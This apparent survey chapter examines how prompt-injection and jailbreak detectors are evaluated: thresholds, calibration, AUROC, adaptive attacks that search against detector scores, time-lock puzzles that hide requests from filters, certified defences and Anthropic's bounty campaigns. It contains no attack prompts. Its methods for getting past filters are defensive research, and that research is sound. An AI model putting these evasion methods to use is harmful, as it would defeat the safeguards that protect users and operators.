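A general-purpose language model, asked whether each input contained an injection, failed differently, because its own frozen threshold was too strict for documents. At that threshold it missed 80.5% of the hijacks but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Its AUROC was 0.909, and a lower threshold would catch more hijacks. A buyer can't tell from the miss rate alone whether a detector needs a new threshold, which takes an afternoon to set, or new training because it cannot rank attacks above harmless documents.

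Biswas ran the planted instructions against two small language models with no other defence, and about four in ten succeeded. Attacks that the two larger detectors had missed succeeded about as often as those they had caught, so the detectors were not mainly missing weaker attacks that could safely be let through.

These figures came from the fourth version of the experiment. In the first, Biswas scored each planted instruction alone instead of inside a document. Protect AI's detector gives the same instructions an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside a document. In the second version, a detector trained for the study flagged nearly every document because the documents were unlike its training prompts. The third counted harmless requests, such as one to recommend a book, as missed attacks. Any of these versions could have produced a publishable miss rate, so a report has to describe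 exactly what the detector received and what counted as an attack.

### Why calibration error hides confident misses

Biswas measures how harmless the missed attacks look to a detector by their severity:

S = the average of 1 − p over all missed attacks,

where p is the detector's score. An S of 1 means that every missed attack scored 0. Wherever there were enough misses to estimate it, S lay between 0.99 and 1.00, including for the language model used as a detector.

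S is high partly because a missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so S must exceed one minus the threshold. For Meta's larger filter, which had a threshold of 0.004, S had to be above 0.996. The average scores of the missed attacks are better evidence because they were between two and thirty times lower than the threshold. S was also near 0.99 in the first and third of the discarded experiments, so a high value doesn't show that the test was sound. S would be more useful for a detector with a threshold of 0.5, where a missed attack could score anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

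Missed attacks barely affect an average calibration error when harmless documents far outnumber them. Meta's larger filter got its low error of 0.06 on a test with 60 documents containing planted scams or misinformation and 778 harmless ones. A program that scored all 838 documents 0 would miss every attack but have a calibration error of only 0.072, because its average score would be 0 and 7.2% of the documents were attacks.

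Improving the calibration doesn't help either. Shire and Kim rescaled the scores of two detectors they had trained, which halved the calibration error, but the detectors still wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of the harmless security-related prompts in PIDS-Bench. Rescaling keeps inputs in the same order, so it can't produce any new combination of false-positive rate and detection rate. In one training run, about a third of those harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher, making the false alarms as extreme as the misses Biswas reported.

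### A threshold set on the wrong harmless prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues studied jailbreak detectors that, like Fomin's, read signals inside the language model they protect. The jump from a nominal 5% false-positive rate to between 11.6% and 27.2% concerns one of them, called MTK, across four language models. The first threshold came from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. The second came from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. For two of the models, the results were:

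| Language model | Threshold set on | Real users' harmless prompts flagged | Average detection rate, 12 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Curated instructions | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 | Real users' prompts | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 | Curated instructions | 11.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 | Real users' prompts | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The 96.5% detection rate came with a false-positive rate of nearly one in four. A developer who measured false positives on more curated instructions would have found a rate of about 5% and had no reason to doubt it or the detection rate.

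The threshold was too low because curated instructions score lower than what real people type. MTK makes this worse because it compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, and 300 of the 800 harmless ones come from Dolly. The calibration prompts were not in the reference set, but they resembled prompts that were. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar problem in other designs. With thresholds set on Dolly, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5% on a second collection of real conversations. Removing the conversations with obvious signs of a jailbreak hardly changed this. Thresholds carried over better, though not perfectly, from one collection of real prompts to the other.

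### How a high AUROC can go with almost no detections

With the threshold reset on real users' prompts, MTK guarding Llama 3 caught 0.2% of attacks from a jailbreak family called SAA, although its AUROC on that family was 0.918. That AUROC would have meant a detection rate of about 63% if the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width.

The two numbers are compatible because attacks made by one method can all get nearly the same score. Suppose these attacks all score higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate is above all the attacks' scores and catches none of them, while a threshold set for 9% catches them all.

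The same reasoning shows what an AUROC can guarantee. A missed attack scores below the threshold, so at a false-positive rate of α it outranks at most a share 1 − α of the harmless inputs. A detected attack can outrank all of them. If the detection rate is d, the AUROC, A, is therefore at most (1 − d)(1 − α) + d, and rearranging gives

d ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/α.

For Fomin's random split, where A is 0.996, this bound guarantees at least 60% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. For the left-out datasets, where A is 0.912, it guarantees no detection until the false-positive rate exceeds 8.8%. The detector did better than this minimum but still missed many attacks. With its threshold set for a 3% false-positive rate on harmless collections, it caught 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of planted injections from left-out datasets. With the threshold set for a 0.4% false-positive rate, it caught about 20% of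 each.

SAA was not an isolated case. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 16 pairs, combining four detector designs with four language models. In 11 pairs, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but caught less than 20% of the attacks in at least one sizeable family. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no pair detected more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

The published SAA examples all contain the same underlying request, so the detector's failure on them may have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore applied SAA to 850 different requests. With Llama 3, MTK caught 0.7% of the requests with SAA's added text and 96.9% of the same requests without it, so the low detection rate was due to the attack method.

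### Why more examples of one family can weaken the rest

The obvious fix for a detector that misses a family of attacks is to give it examples of that family. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA examples that were not in the test, and reset the threshold each time. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests.

| Language model | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: with SAA examples | Other 11 families: control | Other 11 families: with SAA examples |
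|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

The repair worked on three models, but on two of them it reduced detection of the other attack families. On Mistral it failed completely and also eliminated most of the other detections.

These side effects follow from how MTK computes its score. For each layer of the language model, it finds the harmless references closest to a prompt and counts how many malicious references are closer still. It then flags prompts whose counts look unusual for a harmless prompt. New references change the counts for every prompt, including the harmless ones that set the threshold. The threshold then moves, and MTK may miss a family of attacks it used to detect. A detector without a reference set wouldn't fail in quite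 this way, but any retraining can shift its scores, so a developer who adds examples of one family has to test all the others again.

Random changes to the reference set can matter as much. With the test prompts and everything else fixed, MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which references were drawn. Tehabsim and colleagues also reran the whole procedure with 50 random seeds. The seed MTK's developers released ranked second by average AUROC on Llama 2 and first on the other three models. The released results are accurate for the released version, but anyone who rebuilds the detector should expect worse results.

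Shire and Kim found a similar limit when they tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data of their best detector. The false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they had written in the same style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from public collections. Testing only on their own prompts would have made the change look successful. Increasing the number of added examples from 100 to as many as 419 did not improve results on the public prompts.

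### One threshold for every benchmark

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) is a preprint in which a vendor evaluates its own product, Constellation Network's Gate filter. Vendors sometimes choose a different threshold for each benchmark, which no customer could do with live traffic, but Goehausen and Sousa applied one threshold to 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 prompts. They report a detection rate of 95.4% at a false-positive rate of 1.0%.

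Using a single threshold makes the test fairer, but it is still not a held-out test. The main results come from a random split, so Gate had trained on other prompts from all 16 benchmarks. Goehausen and Sousa also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which Gate scored far below average on a benchmark built around role-playing. They chose the threshold using the same predictions they report results on, although another passage says they chose it on separate data. This probably biases the results only slightly, because there is one threshold and more than 3,000 harmless prompts. Still, they chose the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, so the reported 1.0% is not evidence of the rate on new traffic.

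Goehausen and Sousa report a headline F1 score of 97.4% for Gate, but about 73% of the prompts were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 84.4%. On its two worst benchmarks, Gate's F1 was 74.6% and 80.2%. Goehausen and Sousa list what they did not test, including attackers who adapt to the filter, very long documents, and legal, clinical or financial text. They also warn that the deployed product has had further training on internal data, so customers may see different results. A certificate based on the preprint would therefore not cover the deployed model.

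Shire and Kim chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on separate validation data, then fixed them before running any of the stress tests in PIDS-Bench. When they trained the same detector five times, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while F1 stayed close to 0.988. Gate's thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across its five training rounds. F1 barely changes over a wide range of thresholds on such data, so small chance differences in training determine which threshold scores highest. An operator who retrains a detector and keeps the old threshold may get a very different false-positive rate.

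The stress tests also separate failures that a single average would combine. One of Shire and Kim's detectors caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary, with few false alarms. On legal text, it caught 99.2% of attacks but flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detector under different test conditions and found that none was best in all of them. A simple model based on word patterns did surprisingly well on a set of difficult harmless prompts. A ranking from one held-out test may therefore not apply to a customer with different documents.

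### How far these results reach

Most of the attacks in these tests were already public, although Shire and Kim had a language model write new ones for their tests on specialised subjects such as programming and law. None of the results above involved an attacker who adapted to the detector. Such adaptation usually makes detection harder still, so the detection rates are optimistic in that respect.

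In other respects, these results may be too pessimistic or dated. The four language models in Tehabsim and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fomin's main results cover models of up to 27 billion, and a partial check at 70 billion showed a similar pattern. Companies with larger models and private attack data may have better detectors, but outsiders would need access to run these tests on them.

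The samples are also narrow. With only twelve jailbreak families tested, how well the detectors would catch a new family is very uncertain. Biswas took all the planted instructions from one benchmark, and half of the test documents were no longer than 19 tokens, roughly a sentence, so the results may not hold for long e-mails or reports. PIDS-Bench contains only single messages in English. Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts whether or not they worked. When they checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 contained harmful content that someone could act on.

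### What a held-out report must disclose

A buyer, certifier or court can interpret a held-out result only if the tester discloses:

- what stayed out of training, how the tester grouped attacks into datasets or families, when the tester fixed that grouping, and which duplicates or close relatives remained in training;
- the exact version tested, including any reference data, how many versions the developer tried, how the developer chose this one, and whether customers receive the same one;
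- the calibration data, the frozen threshold, and any results that come from the data used to choose it;
- the measured false-positive rate on traffic like the customer's, listed separately for sources such as e-mails, tool outputs and security staff;
- the detection rate and number of attacks for every left-out family at the frozen threshold, including the worst;
- the share of attacks in the test data, if the report gives F1, precision or an average calibration error, since all three depend on it;
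- the form in which the detector received each attack, and whether the missed attacks worked against the system behind it;
- what the attackers knew about the detector, and whether they could change their attacks in response.

For MTK on Llama 3, a developer could report an average AUROC of 0.962, but the false-positive and detection rates at a set threshold would be more useful. With a threshold set on about 1,000 prompts from real users, the released version flagged 3.2% of 500 other harmless prompts. Its detection rate ranged from 0.2% to 95.6% across twelve published attack families, none of them adapted to the detector.

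## Detectors tested by attackers who adapt to them

Detectors that stop a fixed list of attacks often fail once an attacker can study them and try again. Image recognition researchers found this years before anyone sold chatbot filters, and the testing rules they drew up still apply.

### Ten image detectors and the rules that followed

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017 several groups had stopped trying to label adversarial images correctly and were building detectors to reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten of these detectors against three attackers. The first did not know the detector existed, the second knew how it was trained but did not have the trained detector, and the third knew everything about it.

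An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors got past all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't take it into account. When the attacker did, every attack succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration. Keeping a detector's details secret hardly helped, since attacks developed on a copy of the most resistant detector, trained on different data, still worked against the original 90% of the time.

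Carlini and Wagner asked developers to report the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires adaptive attacks to come after the defence is complete, so a developer who changes the defence needs a new test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) added that every defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, no experiment could disprove a claim about the defence. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Developers may keep a secret only if they can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it through queries, as with an encryption key. Testers must also keep to the threat model, because an attack outside it may show that a defence is of little use but doesn't refute the developer's claim.

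Good rules for adaptive testing did not ensure that developers attacked their own defences well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

### Twelve language-model defences

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues did the same for language models. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the twelve are stand-alone detectors that earlier sections describe: Protect AI's, Meta's, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

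The detector tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office and travel chores with simulated tools. A language model wrote an instruction to plant in the assistant's reading matter, saw the detector's score and verdict and the assistant's reaction, and tried again, up to 800 times. An attack counted only if the assistant carried out the attacker's task, so it had to pass the detector and also persuade the model behind it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as that model, the results were:

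| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Stock attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Meta | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard looks best, but the assistant finished only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues did not set the detectors to a common false-positive rate, so PIGuard may recognise attacks better or may block more of everything. Meta's filter left ordinary work almost intact but hardly impeded the attacker.

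The model behind the detector also affects the result. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 75% with Meta's filter, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. If Google advertised that 44% of scenarios withstood attack with Model Armor, it would be crediting its detector with 25 percentage points that GPT-5 Mini achieves without one.

More than 500 people also attacked these and other defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch what the assistant did, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was present. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran only once on each. Of the three people who attempted all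 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, even in scenarios where someone succeeded. With Meta's filter in front of GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% got through.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

A success rate of 71% depends on the attacker as much as on the detector. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much the attacker matters by setting teams of AI agents to attack language models in 100 simulated scenarios. They switched off any separate detectors, but the results of a detector test depend on the same conditions.

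Testers should first report whether the attacker could see the detector's score, only its verdict, or only what the assistant did next. An attacker who sees the score can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 61% of attacks within 150 queries when the attacking agents could read its reasoning, and 73% when they could not.

The number of queries an attacker is allowed can change a test's result. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 87% of attacks within 150 queries and 66% within the full budget of 320. Many published comparisons let each attack method keep its own search settings. *Fair ASR* (2026) criticises this practice because the method that looks better may just have had more tries. Time should be reported separately from the number of queries. The best participant in the human competition needed as few as 50 queries for a success, but people take far longer over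 each query than a program does.

A defence can look perfect when the attacker is weak. Gemini 4 Argon withstood all 100 attacks within 150 queries against each of three less capable attacking models, but only 87% when the attacker was a copy of itself. Test results therefore go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the detector doesn't change. Laboratories that certify face checks rate the skill and equipment an attack requires, and a report on a prompt filter could include the same ratings.

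Independent testing matters because outsiders found what the developers of those thirteen defences had missed, even though the developers were competent and knew they ought to attack their own work. Outside testers also need a reason, such as a prize, to keep looking after the obvious ideas fail.

The tester should set the stopping rule and the definition of success before testing begins. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that browse the web, defines success before each attack and restores the simulated environment to the same state before each attempt.

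When an attack succeeds by producing a harmful answer rather than a forbidden action, errors by the language model judging the answers can badly distort the measured success rate. The judges chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous. If 50 of 1,000 answers were hazardous, judges with those error rates would flag about 42 of them and about 360 safe answers, giving a measured rate of 40% when the true rate is 5%.

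Finally, the threshold and the false-positive rate have to stay fixed, as in a held-out test. Otherwise a developer can pass by lowering the threshold until the filter blocks nearly everything.

An insurer may want these results expressed as the attacker's cost per success. *TRACE* (2026) calculates this by dividing the attacker's average spending per target by the success rate, then compares the result with the same figure for an undefended model. If an attacker always succeeds after 20 queries without a detector, but uses 200 and succeeds half the time with one, the number of queries per success rises from 20 to 400. The detectors in the table had a much smaller effect. With them, the median number of queries to a first success was 1.6 to 3.5 times as high, although the medians exclude scenarios where the search ended without a success.

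### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

One working attack disproves the claim that a detector stops all attacks of some kind, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim, because the tester may only have run out of ideas. When Carlini and Wagner first tailored an attack to one detector, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They worked out why, changed the attack and got past the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked moderately robust.

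How much a failure proves depends on how often the test finds a weakness that exists. The 29 shared scenarios give a rough estimate for Nasr and colleagues' automated search. People showed that every scenario was breakable, and the search missed 31% of them. Suppose a certifier starts out 90% sure that a system is breakable, and the search then fails. The probability that it is breakable becomes

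(0.9 × 0.31) / (0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1) = 0.74.

So the certifier should still expect a weakness. If the test missed only 5% of breakable systems, the same calculation would give 0.31. Testers can estimate this miss rate by including a few detectors with known weaknesses and counting how many they break. A longer campaign should miss fewer weaknesses, which is one reason Anthropic's months of paid attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers are stronger evidence than an afternoon's test.

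### Is the test fair to the detector?

Nasr and colleagues accept that they were testing whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Real attackers may not see scores or have unlimited computing power, but half of the team's successful attacks on each detector took fewer than 50 queries, and the human competitors succeeded without any scores. Three of the four detectors are also free to download, so anyone can run them and read their scores.

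The objection is stronger for the assistant. The search had access to its victim's reactions, whereas someone who emails an instruction to a stranger may never learn what happened. Such an attacker has to practise on a similar assistant and hope that the attack also works on the target. Often it won't. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people found in a public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

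Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that a detector can block unsophisticated attackers, and for some buyers that is worth paying for. Their table shows that this benefit depends on the detector. PIGuard reduced the success rate of the stock attack from 30% to zero, but Meta's filter reduced it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. These results come from a single attack template, so they don't show how the filters perform against unsophisticated attackers in general, but a vendor who claims its detector blocks such attackers should have to supply the figures.

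Reproducibility is a harder problem because most researchers keep their attack programs private for fear of misuse, so nobody else can run them when a new model appears. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source adaptive attacker that they could reproduce. A successful attack is still easy to check, because the tester can give it to the vendor or certifier to run in confidence. When a search fails, there is no attack to run, so the search's logs and settings matter more.

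### Defences that held up in 2026

In the closest thing to a replication, Kurakin and colleagues used the same 80 scenarios to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's separate defences switched on. Within 25 queries, the open-source attacker succeeded in 2 scenarios and their own version succeeded in 6. In the 2025 test, Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro had already failed in about 45% of scenarios after a similar number of queries. Google's newer system therefore looks harder to break, but the attacking model was also different, and more queries would probably have produced more successful attacks.

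Defences that don't try to recognise attacks get better results. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an assistant takes against fixed rules about what it may do. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%. The researchers used one small model and one hand-written attack template, and they call the result a single small data point.

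*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from an assistant. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking for secrets is easier than detecting attacks in general, because the operator knows in advance which secrets to look for.

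Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because their attacks would nearly always have failed against it. In these designs, the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, so that text can't add steps. But the assistant then can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. The twelve defences they broke therefore don't represent everything a buyer could install, although they include four detectors of the kind buyers most often meet.

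### Proof within a declared set of changes

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, provided the developer specifies exactly which changes the attacker can make. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Suppose an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at the end. The software makes 20 shortened copies of the prompt, removing the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs an ordinary filter on the full prompt and every copy, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions is the request without its disguise, so if the filter flags that version, the software will block the prompt whatever 20 or fewer tokens the attacker adds at the end.

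The filter recognised 92% of the undisguised requests in a public collection, so its certified detection rate is also 92% when those requests carry any such addition of up to 20 tokens. It wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts. The 92% itself was measured on known requests rather than proven, and the proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request or adds 21 tokens. Extending the proof to more kinds of change soon becomes impractical. For a 100-token prompt, the filter would have to check about 1,800 versions if the 20 tokens could form a block anywhere, and more than 10²⁰ if they could be scattered.

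Attacks on images are usually limited to a distance ε between the original and the altered picture. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's margin, the gap between its highest score and the runner-up, to detect these attacks. If a small change to an image can move the scores only a limited amount, an image pushed into the wrong class by such a change must have a small margin. That margin is at most cLε, where L limits how fast the scores can change and c is a fixed constant. A detector that rejects every image with a margin this small will catch every successful attack within distance ε.

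It will also reject many harmless images. On one standard network, the false-positive rate was 93.6% at a distance of 0.5, and retraining the network to resist attacks reduced it to 32.2%. Nobody can compute a useful L for all inputs to such a network, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. With these estimates, their detectors for a standard network rejected every attack they tried within the distance, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks.

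*RS-Del* (2023) provides an equivalent certificate for malware detectors, covering attacks that insert, delete or replace up to a limited number of bytes. All three certificates concern altered versions of inputs the detector already handles. A new attack family will usually fall outside the limit, so the certificate won't apply to it.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and copies its label. The search always succeeds because the original is one such image. Any image it finds is within ε of the original,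 where the detector labels every image it accepts correctly, so the copied label is right.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem lets certifiers check a claim without attacking anything. One published image detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5%, so it handled at least 56% of images correctly at a distance of 4. The theorem implies that a classifier could then be right on 56% of images at a distance of 2, where the best one Tramèr knew of was right on only 10%. Twelve of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined implied such breakthroughs, which their developers had not mentioned. More likely, most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks.

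Tramèr's theorem doesn't show that robust detectors are impossible, because a very slow robust classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. The theorem also applies only when the distance between inputs obeys the usual rules of geometry. That excludes attacks that place a sticker of a fixed size on an image, and it makes the theorem little help with prompt filters, since an attacker can rewrite a text completely.

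*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks harmless. The model has time to open the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The paper proves a similar result for filters on a model's answers, in cases where it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.

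The theorem rules out a fast filter that protects every possible model placed behind it, so no amount of testing could support a vendor's claim to sell one. It doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, or detectors that read the model's internal signals, like those Tehabsim and colleagues tested. A fast filter could also still catch most of the attacks that people actually send. The models in these proofs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that any model on sale behaves like them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models are contrived, but they argue that weaknesses which looked equally artificial in cryptography have later led to real thefts.

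## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a red-team campaign as evidence

Constitutional Classifiers are detectors that Anthropic runs alongside its Claude models, mainly to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions. It has published the numbers of serious successes and queries, so anyone can work out how strong the evidence is.

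### What the classifiers screen

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model writes training examples for the rules, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on those examples. One reads the user's prompt. The other scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it and cuts it off if the score passes the threshold.

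Attackers learned to get answers that looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt but takes 50% more compute to run. To reduce compute, they then screened exchanges with a lighter classifier and sent only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a heavier one. In their final system, the first classifier computes a weighted sum of Claude's own activations, much like Fomin's detector. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

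An attack that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second. In the earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, so the threshold depends on attacks they already had.

### Thresholds and false alarms

For the three earlier systems in their comparison, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the two-stage system, they set the threshold for the second classifier on its own. They then ran the final system in the background on live traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure counts any real attacks as well as false positives, and nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

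The average does not show differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. In the 2026 tests, the activation-based classifier flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

Sharma and colleagues had also used attacks to set thresholds. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding limits on false alarms. The resulting system blocked over 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Those attempts used methods absent from the training data, but Sharma and colleagues describe them as a subset of the jailbreak collection they used to choose the thresholds. The thresholds may therefore have worked better on these attempts than they would on new attacks.

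### How the campaigns worked

For the first campaign, Anthropic invited 405 people through the bounty platform HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make a Claude model guarded by the classifiers answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and the testers' own accounts that this took 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

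The testers attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to have offered it to customers. The improved version, which refused far less, did not go through the same campaign.

One report did appear to answer everything, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the classifier but not about the whole product, because an attacker would still have received the text.

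The campaigns in the 2026 paper used eight questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist built from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets passing answers to at least six of the eight questions, so five perfect answers don't qualify. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system.

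### How much the counts can show

Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries, because some systems were tested much more than others. The table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals, which assume that discoveries are independent and equally likely on every query. If the true rate were at the lower limit of an interval, there would be a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many vulnerabilities as were found, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of finding that many or fewer.

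| System | Discoveries | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

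The exchange classifier's discovery rate is about half the older system's, but the counts alone don't establish an improvement. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the two systems' 921,000 queries. If both were equally hard to break, it would be expected to account for about 3.7 of the 15 discoveries. The chance of it having two or fewer would be about 25%. The corresponding chance for the final system compared with the older one is about 15%.

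Red-teamers made 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries against the three newer systems. If these systems were no harder to break than the older one, their share of the discoveries would be this low only about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it is weaker than the 4.5% figure implies because nobody planned the grouping in advance. Anthropic would need about two million queries against each of two systems to have an 80% chance of confirming a twofold difference between them.

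The paper's best-known result is that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system in 198,000 queries. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that gets passing answers to all eight questions. Testers had found four on the older system in 695,000 queries. At that rate, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none in 198,000 queries on the older system too.

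Discovery times are also weak evidence. The one high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues call the highest minimum time for any system. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. They acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on the amount of testing, so they prefer the rate per query.

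Even the intervals in the table are probably too narrow, since several of the 13 discoveries may come from one working method.

### What changed between rounds

The tests also differed in which model each system guarded. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system guarded Opus 4, and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because the 2025 study had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible, but a newer model may refuse more requests by itself, and the discovery rate doesn't separate the effect of those refusals from the effect of the classifier.

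For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. It also raised the top reward to $35,000, moved money from narrow attacks to universal ones, and gave testers the old questions and their grading checklists. Better rewards and information should help attackers, so a lower discovery rate would be more impressive. The new questions could raise or lower the rate.

Anthropic also stopped charging testers' queries against a limited credit. When queries are free, testers may send more speculative ones, which would lower the discovery rate even if the classifiers stayed the same. The paper counts only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. This filter would also exclude testers whom the classifiers rarely stopped.

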